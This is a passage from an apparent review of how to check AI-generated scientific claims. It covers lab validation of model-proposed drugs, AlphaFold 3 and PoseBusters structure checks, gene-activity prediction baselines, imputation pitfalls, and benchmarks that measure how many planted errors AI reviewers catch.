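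A system makes a true prediction when it gives its answer before it has the measurements that will test it. BioDiscoveryAgent, for example, chooses which genes a lab should alter to produce a given effect, then uses the results to choose the next ones. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that by the fifth round of experiments, BioDiscoveryAgent was on average 21% better at choosing genes than standard statistical methods across six datasets. One of these was an unpublished dataset on engineered immune cells, but the average doesn't show how well the system did on that dataset alone.

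It can be hard to establish that a result was unavailable to the model. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026) recounts how Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, took days to produce an idea about antibiotic resistance that a team at Imperial College had developed over a decade and not yet published. A lab's earlier papers and talks can contain much of an unpublished idea, so a checker should find out what was already public. The Kosmos team faced a similar problem when it tested Kosmos on findings about neuron connections that were already online. The team repeated the run with models trained before the findings appeared, and Kosmos again reached the main results.

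### AI proposals tested in the laboratory

An experiment can show whether changing one thing changes another, which existing data often can't. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would work together against breast cancer cells while sparing healthy ones. It proposed 12 pairs, all of drugs for other conditions, and the researchers tested every pair on one breast cancer cell line and one line of noncancerous breast cells.

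They scored each pair by how much better it worked than the stronger of its two drugs alone, so a score above zero means the combination helped. They also tested two pairs of standard cancer drugs as positive controls, which should work, and two pairs of unrelated drugs as negative controls, which shouldn't. GPT-4 also chose the controls.

Five of GPT-4's 12 pairs scored above zero on the cancer cells, and three beat both positive controls. Both negative controls scored below zero, as expected, but so did one of the positive controls. Beating both positive controls was therefore easier than it sounds, since the other scored only 1.02. The best pair scored 4.83.

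The researchers then gave GPT-4 the results and asked for new drug pairs. Three of the four it proposed scored above zero. Three pairs from the first round scored above zero again when the researchers retested them. But one of these, disulfiram with hydroxychloroquine, had worked better on the cancer cells than on the healthy cells in the first round, and worked better on the healthy cells in the second.

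The retest did not include the best pair from the first round, itraconazole with atenolol. GPT-4's explanation for this pair was that itraconazole damages the cell membrane. Itraconazole does this in fungi by blocking production of ergosterol, a molecule that human cells don't make. The prediction came true in the first round even though the explanation was false, so a successful experiment supports only the claim it tests.

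The researchers found none of the 12 pairs in the cancer literature, although other scientists had already tested several of the individual drugs on the same cell line. The results apply only to one kind of breast cancer cell grown in a dish. Other breast cancers depend on different genes and hormones, so a claim that these pairs "treat breast cancer" would go far beyond the evidence.

Robin, a system from FutureHouse, went through a longer cycle of proposals and experiments on dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a common cause of vision loss. It proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye engulf more debris, and listed 30 existing drugs that might do this. A language model ranked the drugs, as *Musing 120* describes. The researchers tested ten drugs in the first round, and one, Y-27632, made the cells engulf more, according to FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific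 discovery with Robin*.

Robin used the results to propose a second set of drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma. DeepLearning.AI's *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that ripasudil increased engulfing 1.89-fold over untreated cells by Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold by a human's. In an update, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) report that the work, by then published in *Nature*, included tests on cells taken directly from human eyes.

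The novelty of the idea is debatable. Nobody had previously linked ripasudil to dry AMD, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, but doctors already used drugs of the same type for other eye conditions. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist "largely straightforward."

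The amount of debris the cells engulf is also a proxy, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, which is patients' sight. The experiments support the claim that ripasudil makes these cells engulf more, but showing that the drug preserves sight would require a trial in patients.

Selective testing can make a system look more accurate than it is. Google's researchers gave experts Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked drug proposals for treating a type of leukemia. The experts chose five to test, and three of those drugs killed leukemia cells, according to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Co-Scientist, an Agent That Generates Research Hypotheses*. The success rate was 60% for the experts' choices, but for all 30 it could be anywhere from 10%, if the 25 untested drugs all failed, to 93%, if they all worked. Testing a few randomly chosen proposals alongside the experts' favorites would give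 a better estimate of the system's own accuracy.

### Designing an experiment for the CSK claim

A useful experiment must be able to prove the claim wrong. The false claim "CSK directly activates human SRC" is a convenient example because the right answer is already known, but the same approach works for untested claims.

"Directly" means that no other protein is needed, so the first experiment should use purified proteins in a test tube. The lab mixes SRC and CSK with ATP, the molecule that supplies phosphate, and measures how quickly SRC attaches phosphate to a test peptide, a short piece of protein. SRC must have its tail and start out partly active, so that its activity can go up or down.

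| Mixture | Purpose | Expected result if CSK inhibits SRC |
|---|---|---|
| SRC alone | Gives the starting level | Moderate activity |
| SRC with CSK | Tests the claim | Activity falls |
| SRC with a disabled CSK that can't attach phosphate | Shows whether CSK acts by attaching phosphate | No change |
| SRC without tyrosine 530, plus CSK | Shows whether the effect depends on that site | No change |
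| CSK alone | Shows whether CSK itself acts on the test peptide | Almost no activity |
| SRC with a known inhibitor | Shows that the test can detect a fall | Activity falls |
| SRC with a known activator | Shows that the test can detect a rise | Activity rises |

The claim that CSK activates SRC is refuted if working CSK lowers SRC's activity and the controls behave as expected. It would be supported if working CSK raised SRC's activity and disabled CSK didn't. If nothing changes, the lab should check whether SRC has gained a phosphate at tyrosine 530. If it hasn't, the CSK may have been damaged, and the experiment can't settle the claim.

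A test tube lacks the membrane and the other proteins that affect SRC in a cell, so the second experiment should remove CSK from human cells. If the claim that CSK activates SRC is correct, removing CSK should make SRC less active. If SRC instead becomes more active, and adding back working CSK returns it to normal but adding disabled CSK does not, the result counts against the claim.

Labs often measure the phosphate at tyrosine 419 as a proxy for SRC's activity, but this can mislead. The antibodies that detect it may also recognize SRC's close relatives, which are almost identical around that site, so the lab should separate SRC from them first. Cells can also break down overactive SRC, so the total signal may fall even though each remaining SRC molecule is more active. Dividing the signal by the amount of SRC corrects for this.

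The lab should write down which result would refute the claim before it starts, and whoever takes the measurements shouldn't know which samples lack CSK. It should repeat the whole experiment several times, since measuring one sample three times shows only how precise the instrument is. The lab should also test several cell types. If removing CSK raised SRC activity in immune cells but lowered it in colon cells, the lab would need to state the claim separately for each cell type and check whether the drop in colon cells had an indirect cause.

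## Checking generated structures and measurements

Generative models also produce protein structures and tables of measurements. These are claims about the organism, even though they contain no sentences to look up. A predicted structure of SRC, for example, is a claim about the position of each of the protein's atoms.

How carefully to check such output depends on its use. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) discusses ten uses in omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. If a model suggests that a drug binds the protein SRC and a lab then tests the drug, a false suggestion wastes time and money, but the test will probably expose it. Researchers can mistake an effect that never occurred for one that was observed if the model generates the test results.

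Burger therefore asks how to use each tool so that an undetected hallucination won't lead to a false discovery. The ten uses fall into three families:

| Purpose | Uses | What an undetected hallucination could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas to test | Screening candidates before lab tests; adjusting a simulated process; asking what would have happened under other conditions | Waste effort on a bad idea or discard a good one |
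| Supplying data for an analysis | Simulating results with no real effect; adding control samples; modifying data, for example to fill gaps | Hide a real effect, or create a false one if the safeguards fail |
| Developing software | Large simulations; resampling; enlarging training sets; storing a model in place of its data | Make an analysis tool less accurate |

*Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), a summary from the French research agency CEA, gives an example from the second family. If a study has too few patients, generating data for more is very risky, because a hallucination could give the disease a feature that no real patient has. Generating data for extra healthy people as a comparison is safer, because hallucinations should make the healthy group more varied, which makes it harder to find a significant difference between the groups.

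This argument assumes that the errors add variety and don't all point in the same direction. Generated people also make the sample look larger than it is. The standard error of an average is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the spread of the values and *n* is the number of values. Adding 60 generated people to 20 real ones, with the same spread, would halve the standard error without anyone measuring another person, so a chance difference could look significant.

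Storing a model in place of its data also seems riskier than Burger suggests, because a later checker could rerun the analysis only on imitations of the original measurements.

AI can also alter real data during processing. In an interview for Öz's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (2026), Burger calls this the more common problem. A lab can guard against it by keeping the raw measurements and repeating the analysis without the AI step.

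### Shapes that AlphaFold 3 invents

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the local details come out sharp even where the model is uncertain about the positions. Sharp detail is therefore not evidence that a structure is accurate.

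The problem is clearest in disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, such as roughly the first 80 amino acids of SRC. AlphaFold 3 sometimes hallucinates a neat, compact fold for such a region. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced these hallucinations, but didn't eliminate them, by training the model partly on the output of an older version, whose predictions show disordered regions as long, loose loops.

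AlphaFold 3 also reports a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100, for each part of the structure. Scores above 70 usually count as confident and above 90 as very confident. Abramson and colleagues found that hallucinated regions typically have very low scores, so anyone using a predicted structure should check the scores as well as the shape.

Low confidence scores don't mark every error. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared predictions for 72 mostly disordered proteins with DisProt, a curated database of disorder found in experiments. The paper treated each amino acid as ordered if its score was above 70 and disordered if it was below. The predictions disagreed with DisProt for 32% of the amino acids. The paper classified 22% of all the amino acids as hallucinations and the other 10% as disordered parts that are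 known to take a fixed shape under some conditions. Repeating the prediction did little to reveal errors, because the 15 predictions for each protein had similar scores.

The 22% probably overstates how much structure AlphaFold 3 invented. It includes ordered regions with low scores, where the model failed to recognize a real structure. DisProt also had no record of whether 45 of the proteins fold under some conditions, and the study counted this missing information against the model. For example, the tumor suppressor VHL was among the proteins with more than 70% hallucination, but experiments have shown that it is folded when attached to its partner proteins. The study is better evidence that disordered regions can get high scores than of how often they do.

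A single structure can also mislead when a protein has several shapes. Cereblon, the target of some cancer drugs, is open when alone and closed when a drug is attached, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. SRC's shape also depends on whether CSK has phosphorylated its tail. A checker should therefore ask which state a predicted structure represents.

### What PoseBusters tests

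A binding pose is the position and shape of a small molecule, such as a drug, when it is attached to a protein. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced a free program that checks whether a predicted pose is chemically and physically plausible. These are its main rules:

| Property | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | The molecule has the right formula, bonds and handedness (it isn't a mirror image) |
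| Bond lengths and angles | Each is at least 75% of the lowest expected value and at most 125% of the highest |
| Flat parts | Atoms in certain rings and around carbon double bonds lie within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Internal clashes | Atoms that aren't bonded to each other aren't too close |
| Energy | The pose has at most 100 times the average energy of 50 computer-generated shapes of the molecule |
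| Distance from the protein | Atoms are no closer than 75% of the sum of their radii |
| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the molecule's volume overlaps with the protein, after shrinking the atoms slightly |

One angstrom (Å) is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a typical carbon–carbon bond is about 1.5 Å long. The program applies similar distance and overlap rules to any helper molecules attached to the protein. Buttenschoen and colleagues set the limits loosely enough that nearly all measured poses pass.

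None of these rules tests whether the molecule is in the right place. For that, the program calculates the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the measured pose:

*RMSD* = √(Σ *dᵢ*² / *N*)

Here *dᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom *i*, and *N* is the number of atoms. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if the RMSD is 2 Å or less.

Suppose a model puts a drug in the wrong pocket of SRC, with every atom 10 Å from its correct position. The RMSD is 10 Å, but moving the whole molecule doesn't change its bonds or angles, so the pose passes every rule in the table if the wrong pocket has enough room.

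A predicted pose can also be close to the measured one and still break the rules. TankBind, an early AI system, placed 59% of the molecules in one test within 2 Å of the measured pose, but only 5.9% of its poses both met that threshold and passed all the rules. Newer systems are much better. On a later version of the PoseBusters test set, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 Å, though Abramson and colleagues still found the wrong handedness in 4.4% of cases.

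Physics software can also move the atoms slightly to relieve clashes and strained bonds. Buttenschoen and colleagues found that this made many more AI-generated poses pass. The adjustment can repair a nearly correct pose, but it can also make a wrong one look plausible.

### Changing the protein to test the prediction

A new drug usually has no measured pose to compare with the prediction. One alternative is to change the protein so that the drug should no longer bind, and see whether the prediction changes. Like the disabled CSK in the SRC experiment, the changed protein is a control that should remove the effect.

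Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models in this way. They started with CDK2, another kinase, bound to ATP. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 Å of its measured position. The researchers then replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, using three kinds of change:

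- Glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts.
- Phenylalanine, a bulky one, which fills the pocket.
- Amino acids with very different size and chemistry from the originals.

All four models still placed the ATP in much the same way after the glycine change. After the phenylalanine change, some models shifted the ATP, but the predictions were still biased toward the original pocket. The third change didn't move the ATP out of the pocket either. The team compared these results with physics-based simulations, in which ATP was bound 61% of the time with the original site, 42% with glycine, and never with the other two changes. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence that the models made a mistake, and the other two results are much stronger evidence.

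Some of the wrong poses had overlapping atoms, which PoseBusters could flag. But in another test, the researchers replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. The models still placed at least part of the molecule in the pocket, with no obvious clashes or distorted bonds, so geometric rules would probably have missed the error.

AlphaFold 3's confidence score wasn't a reliable sign of the problem either. In a larger test on 285 pairs of proteins and small molecules, 78% of its predictions with confidence above 80 matched the measured pose before the changes. After the changes, 42% to 52% of the predictions with confidence above 80 still placed the molecule in that pose.

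Masters and colleagues suggest that the models rely on related proteins in their databases, and that changing a few amino acids doesn't alter which relatives they find. This is a reason to distrust these models on questions such as whether a mutation in SRC would stop a drug from binding, but it doesn't make the original CDK2 prediction wrong.

A prediction that does change can still be wrong. When the researchers added one small chemical group to a sugar, the model Chai-1 placed the sugar completely outside its binding pocket, but in the simulations the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time.

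In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced amino acids throughout 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should be especially disruptive. On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins even with 40% of their amino acids replaced. With 20% replaced, its average confidence across all the proteins was 0.62, on a scale where 0.6 or more usually counts as high.

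Nobody measured the altered proteins, so some may really have kept their shape. Stronger evidence comes from 15 other proteins known to switch shape after particular mutations. AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original shape for these. A competing model, ESMFold, changed its predictions more in response to mutations in the main set, but the study didn't establish whether the new shapes were correct.

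### Predicting gene activity

Other models predict measurements that a lab hasn't made yet, such as how the activity of thousands of genes would change if the lab switched one gene on or off. These predictions can look very detailed, so it helps to compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with simple prediction rules. Five were foundation models, already trained on large collections of data on individual cells. The main test used data from a lab experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

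The simplest useful rule adds the two separate effects:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity in unaltered cells

For example, suppose another gene's activity is 5 in unaltered cells, 6 when the lab activates gene A and 7 when it activates gene B, all on a logarithmic scale. The rule predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 when the lab activates both. If the measured value is 7, the two genes may be interacting.

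All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs. The rule can't predict interactions because it assumes there are none, but the models were no better at finding them than a second rule that predicts no change.

The researchers also tested predictions of the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in the training data. No deep learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average result from the training experiments. A linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell performed best. This suggests that data from experiments that alter genes are more useful for this task than data from ordinary cells.

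The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cell lines, most of them cancerous, but later and parallel studies found similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple method beat the best deep learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

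*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that several newer studies have found measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that the question isn't settled. The right measure depends on the use. A lab looking for the one gene that responds most strongly needs a different measure from a lab that wants a small average error across all genes.

Someone who asks a model what happens when immune cells lose CSK can similarly compare its answer with the average result of removing other genes. If the two lists of affected genes are nearly the same, the model has added little information about CSK.

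### Filling in missing values

Instruments often fail to measure some molecules in some samples, and researchers use models to estimate the missing values. These estimates can create a false difference between two groups or hide a real one.

Suppose a lab measures CSK in five healthy samples, which average 10 units, and in five tumor samples, two of which give no reading:

| | True tumor values | After filling the gaps | True average | New average |
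|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false difference | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 8, **5**, 10, **5**, 12 | 10 | 8 |
| A hidden difference | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | **10**, **10**, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 8.8 |

In the first case, tumors and healthy tissue contain the same amount of CSK, but the model fills in low values for the tumors because CSK was usually low in the other tumors it was trained on. The study then appears to confirm that tumors have low CSK, but that result comes from the model's training data. In the second case, the model fills in the healthy average, which shrinks a real difference from 3 units to 1.2.

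Leaving the gaps empty doesn't solve the problem either. Instruments tend to miss the smallest amounts, as in the second case, and the three remaining tumor samples average 8, which is still too high. Burger prefers errors that make unusual samples look ordinary because they are less likely to produce a false discovery, although they may hide a real effect.

A lab should mark every value the model filled in, then repeat the comparison between tumors and healthy tissue without those values and with several other plausible ones. It can also hide some real measurements and see how well the model recovers them, as long as the hidden values include low ones. If tumors and healthy tissue differ only with one way of filling the gaps, the lab should report that it doesn't know whether they differ.

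### When a workflow can catch hallucinations

Rathkopf (2026) argues in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that scientists can draw reliable conclusions using generative models because they rely on a whole workflow, not just the model, and the workflow can filter out bad output or attach a warning to it. Rathkopf accepts skeptics' claims that the models will always hallucinate and that nobody can trace each error to a fault that developers could fix.

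AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking penalizes overlapping atoms and favors structures that expose more of the protein to water, as disordered regions usually do. AlphaFold 3 then attaches confidence scores to the top-ranked structure, so that users can disregard the doubtful parts.

Rathkopf defines a hallucination by comparing the output with the organism or other system it represents, not with the training data. A filter based on the training data could discard real discoveries for being unusual. But to compare an output with the system, scientists must already know a lot about that system, and Rathkopf acknowledges that a reliable workflow may be impossible where that knowledge is missing.

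Users also need evidence that the filter works on cases like theirs. AlphaFold 3's developers tested its confidence scores on proteins outside its training data, which is good evidence that the scores work for ordinary proteins. Masters and Feldman's results show that the scores can stay high for heavily altered proteins, so users can't assume that the filter works on those.

Rathkopf argues that a model's reliability matters even if labs test its predictions, because scientists use their judgment of that reliability to decide which predictions to test. A lab can reject a predicted structure of SRC without an experiment if its atoms overlap in a way that chemists know real atoms don't. Biologists have no comparably complete set of rules for how thousands of genes should respond when a cell loses CSK.

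## Measuring how many false claims the checkers catch

Every method of checking misses some false claims, and its results don't show how many. Suppose a checker flags 125 of the 1,000 claims in a text. An expert can review those 125 to count how many are actually false. But to find out how many false claims the checker missed, someone also has to review the 875 claims it passed, or a sample of them. If 20 of the 875 are false, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two on average, which is too few for a good estimate.

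Planting errors takes less work. This means adding false claims to a text and counting how many the checker flags. If it flags 80 of 100 planted errors, its sensitivity on those errors is 80%. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI research, used both methods on one checker. People confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 warnings (83%), but it found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. The 83% figure alone could easily make the checker seem more thorough than it was.

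### How to plant errors

The planted errors should range from obvious to subtle, because a good overall score could come mostly from easy ones. For CSK, they could look like this:

| Difficulty | True claim | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | The human CSK gene is on chromosome 15. | The human CSK gene is on chromosome 51. (Humans have only 23 pairs.) |
| Moderate | CSK inhibits human SRC. | CSK activates human SRC. |
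| Subtle | CSK phosphorylates human SRC at tyrosine 530. | CSK phosphorylates human SRC at tyrosine 527. |
| Omission | CSK inhibits SRC once other proteins have brought it to the membrane. | CSK inhibits SRC wherever it is present. |

Most claims in the text should stay true, so the test also measures false alarms. The designers should reword some of the true claims too, or the checker may learn to recognize edited sentences.

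The judges, whether people or models, shouldn't know which claims the designers altered or how many they altered. Experts should give their verdicts before they see the checker's or each other's. Whoever decides whether a warning matches a planted error shouldn't know which checker wrote it.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that a checker can't find a list of planted errors by searching the web. The checker could still find the original text online and compare the two versions, so unpublished text is safer.

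Many tests plant an error by changing one statement and leaving the rest of the paper unchanged. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, some edits reversed the direction of an effect in one place but not elsewhere. A checker can catch such an error just by noticing that the paper contradicts itself. The false claim "CSK activates SRC" may contradict nothing else in a text, so a test for biology also needs errors that a checker can find only by consulting an outside source.

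### What the tests have found

An early test called SPOT used real errors instead of planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its warnings matched a known error. The second figure may be too low, because SPOT counted a warning as false even if it identified a real error that nobody had reported. Most of the errors in the biology papers were duplicated images, so the test has little bearing on written claims about genes and proteins.

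These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and a review tool built on it found 89.7%. Part of the improvement comes from a grader that accepted differently worded descriptions of the same error.

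The most detailed recent test covers astrophysics and machine learning. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors at three levels of subtlety in 30 new papers. They also ran each checker on unaltered copies to count false alarms. The table shows the share of errors that three systems found in the astrophysics papers:

| Type of error | SKEPTHICAL | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
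|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citation | 47% | 18% | 27% |
| Wrong number | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Wrong mathematics | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| General, such as a contradiction | 82% | 73% | 56% |
| All | 71% | 61% | 61% |

SKEPTHICAL is the researchers' own system, and the other two worked from much the same detailed instructions. All three did worst on misreported citations. These errors are the most similar to a false claim about CSK, because catching them often requires an outside source. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, while SKEPTHICAL has to read them.

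Compulsory reading made no clear difference in the machine learning papers, where SKEPTHICAL found 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 60%. This is probably because the models already knew that literature well. In biology, compulsory lookups would therefore probably help most with little-studied genes.

Instructions also affected how many errors were found. Claude Code found only 29% of the astrophysics errors when it received a one-sentence request for a review instead of the detailed instructions. A measured sensitivity therefore describes a model together with the instructions and tools it was given.

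In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Omitted conditions in AI-written biology may be just as hard to notice.

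Combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. Someone using all 11 systems in the main comparison would have to read more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers.

Scores from different tests aren't comparable. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified 39.1% of the planted errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. Two of the systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) write only five to ten comments on each paper, which limits how many errors they can catch. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a small model found 27% of the errors in its test. It missed some errors because it reasoned incorrectly about the direction of cause and effect. It noted others in its working log but left them out of the final review, so a test should count only the errors reported to the user.

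Planted errors may also differ from the ones that models make. A checker that catches 95% of wrong names and 40% of dropped conditions has a sensitivity of 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 45.5% on real text in which nine in ten errors are dropped conditions. As with famous and little-studied genes, a separate score for each type of error is more useful than an overall score.

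### From warnings to false claims

The 1,000-claim text is an invented example, but it shows how to use these measurements. Suppose 100 of its claims are false, and the checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The checker wrongly flags 5% of the true claims, but 36% of its warnings (45 of 125) are wrong. Researchers use "false-positive rate" for both figures. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of warnings that are wrong, which was below 10% for most of their systems.

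In practice, nobody knows in advance how many claims are false, and the share that the checker flags is a poor estimate. Here it flags 12.5% of the claims when only 10% are false. If *f* is the flagged share, the true share *p* is:

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10, which is correct. The formula doesn't identify which claims are false, and small errors in the specificity change the result a lot. If the specificity could be anywhere from 93% to 97%, the estimate ranges from 7.5% to 12.3%.

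As with fake references, most warnings would be wrong if false claims were rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would flag 16 of them along with 49 true claims.

A lab might try to save work by checking only the claims that change when a model answers the same question again. Suppose 60 of the 100 false claims don't change, the same share as in the finance study. Only the other 40 would reach the checker. It would catch 80% of those, or 32, instead of the 80 it would catch by checking every claim, and 68 false claims would pass.

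Checking only the claims that vary can still save a lot of work. If 90 of the 900 true claims also vary, the checker has to examine 130 claims instead of 1,000.

### Agreement between experts and between models

When claims come from real AI-written text, experts have to decide which are false, and they don't always agree. In *Large Language Models, Scientific Knowledge and Factuality*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2024) tested statements about fungi and chemicals. They had two specialists label every answer independently and then discuss their disagreements.

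The percentage of matching verdicts can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two experts each call 10 of 100 claims false, but they agree on only 5 of those. Their verdicts match on 90 claims, mostly because both call most claims true. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If experts still disagree after discussing a claim, "contested" is a better gold label than the majority verdict.

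*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tests AI answers to 282 questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. The kappa was 0.518 between two cancer specialists and averaged 0.528 between each specialist and GPT-5, so the model agreed with the specialists about as well as they agreed with each other. However, the specialists and GPT-5 were mostly judging whether answers covered the right points, so these figures don't show how well they would agree on which claims are false.

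PanCanBench uses a separate procedure to detect false claims. A model splits each answer into claims, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check each claim independently with web search. A claim counts as false only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark it as wrong.

This rule reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The table applies it to the 1,000-claim example, assuming that each model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and that their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3:

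| Rule | False claims caught (of 100) | True claims flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80 | 45 |
| Both must call the claim wrong | 69 | 15 |
| Either may call the claim wrong | 91 | 75 |

Requiring both checkers to flag a claim makes sense when comparing models, because false alarms could make a good model look bad. Someone checking a text before acting on it would usually do better to investigate any claim that either checker flags.

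The rule has another weakness in PanCanBench, where GPT-5 also wrote some of the answers. If GPT-5 rates one of its own false claims as true, that vote alone is enough to clear the claim.

To test the procedure, people reviewed 100 answers, half from GPT-5 and half from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's text gives a false-positive rate of 5.8% and a false-negative rate of 3.2%, but the labels in its results table imply the reverse. The text is probably right, because its rates imply that 31 of the answers contained an error, which fits the 53.8% error rate the procedure found for Llama. The table's labels imply 69, which would mean that 19 of GPT-5's 50 answers contained an error even if all of Llama's did.

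On that reading, the models caught 30 of 31 faulty answers and wrongly flagged 4 of 69 sound ones. These are good results, but they apply to whole answers. An answer with three false claims counts as caught if the models agree on just one of them, so the sensitivity for individual claims could be much lower.

### The pull of expected biology

A checker may also do worse when the evidence points to a surprising conclusion. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested this in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, using puzzles that had the same logic but different biology.

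In each puzzle, several laboratories have run some of the same experiments. A copying accident may have reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are reversed. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both records are reversed or neither is. If they report opposite directions, exactly one record is reversed.

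Let *x* be 0 for an unchanged record and 1 for a reversed one. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) gives 0 if two values match and 1 if they differ. Three laboratories might produce these constraints:

*x*(A) ⊕ *x*(B) = 0,  *x*(B) ⊕ *x*(C) = 0,  *x*(A) ⊕ *x*(C) = 1

They can't all hold, because the first two imply that A and C match. The best-supported answer is the one that satisfies the most constraints.

The actual puzzles each had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Twenty-two constraints came from shared experiments, and the other two stated whether a particular laboratory's records were reversed. One answer satisfied 23 constraints, a second satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21.

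Zeevi and colleagues then turned the 22 comparisons into 44 short laboratory reports. In one version, the second-best answer agreed with expected biology in 15 to 21 more reports than the best answer did. In the other version, they removed this advantage by reversing the findings in both reports of selected experiments. For example, two laboratories originally reported that poly(I:C), a molecule that imitates viral RNA, lowered the activity of the immune gene CXCL10. After the change, both reported that poly(I:C) raised it, so the two reports still agreed and the logic was the same.

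The table shows how often each model found the best-supported answer in 48 puzzles:

| Version of the puzzle | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 46 (96%) | 43 (90%) |
| Reports; another answer fits expected biology | 13 (27%) | 31 (65%) |
| Reports; that pull removed | 38 (79%) | 37 (77%) |
| Reports with the pull, plus a request to put the evidence in formal terms | 21 (44%) | 42 (88%) |
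| The same, plus a sentence stating that two laboratories ran each experiment | 44 (92%) | 41 (85%) |

Removing the pull raised Claude's success rate by 52 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 33 to 69). Claude chose the biologically expected answer 34 times with the pull and once without it.

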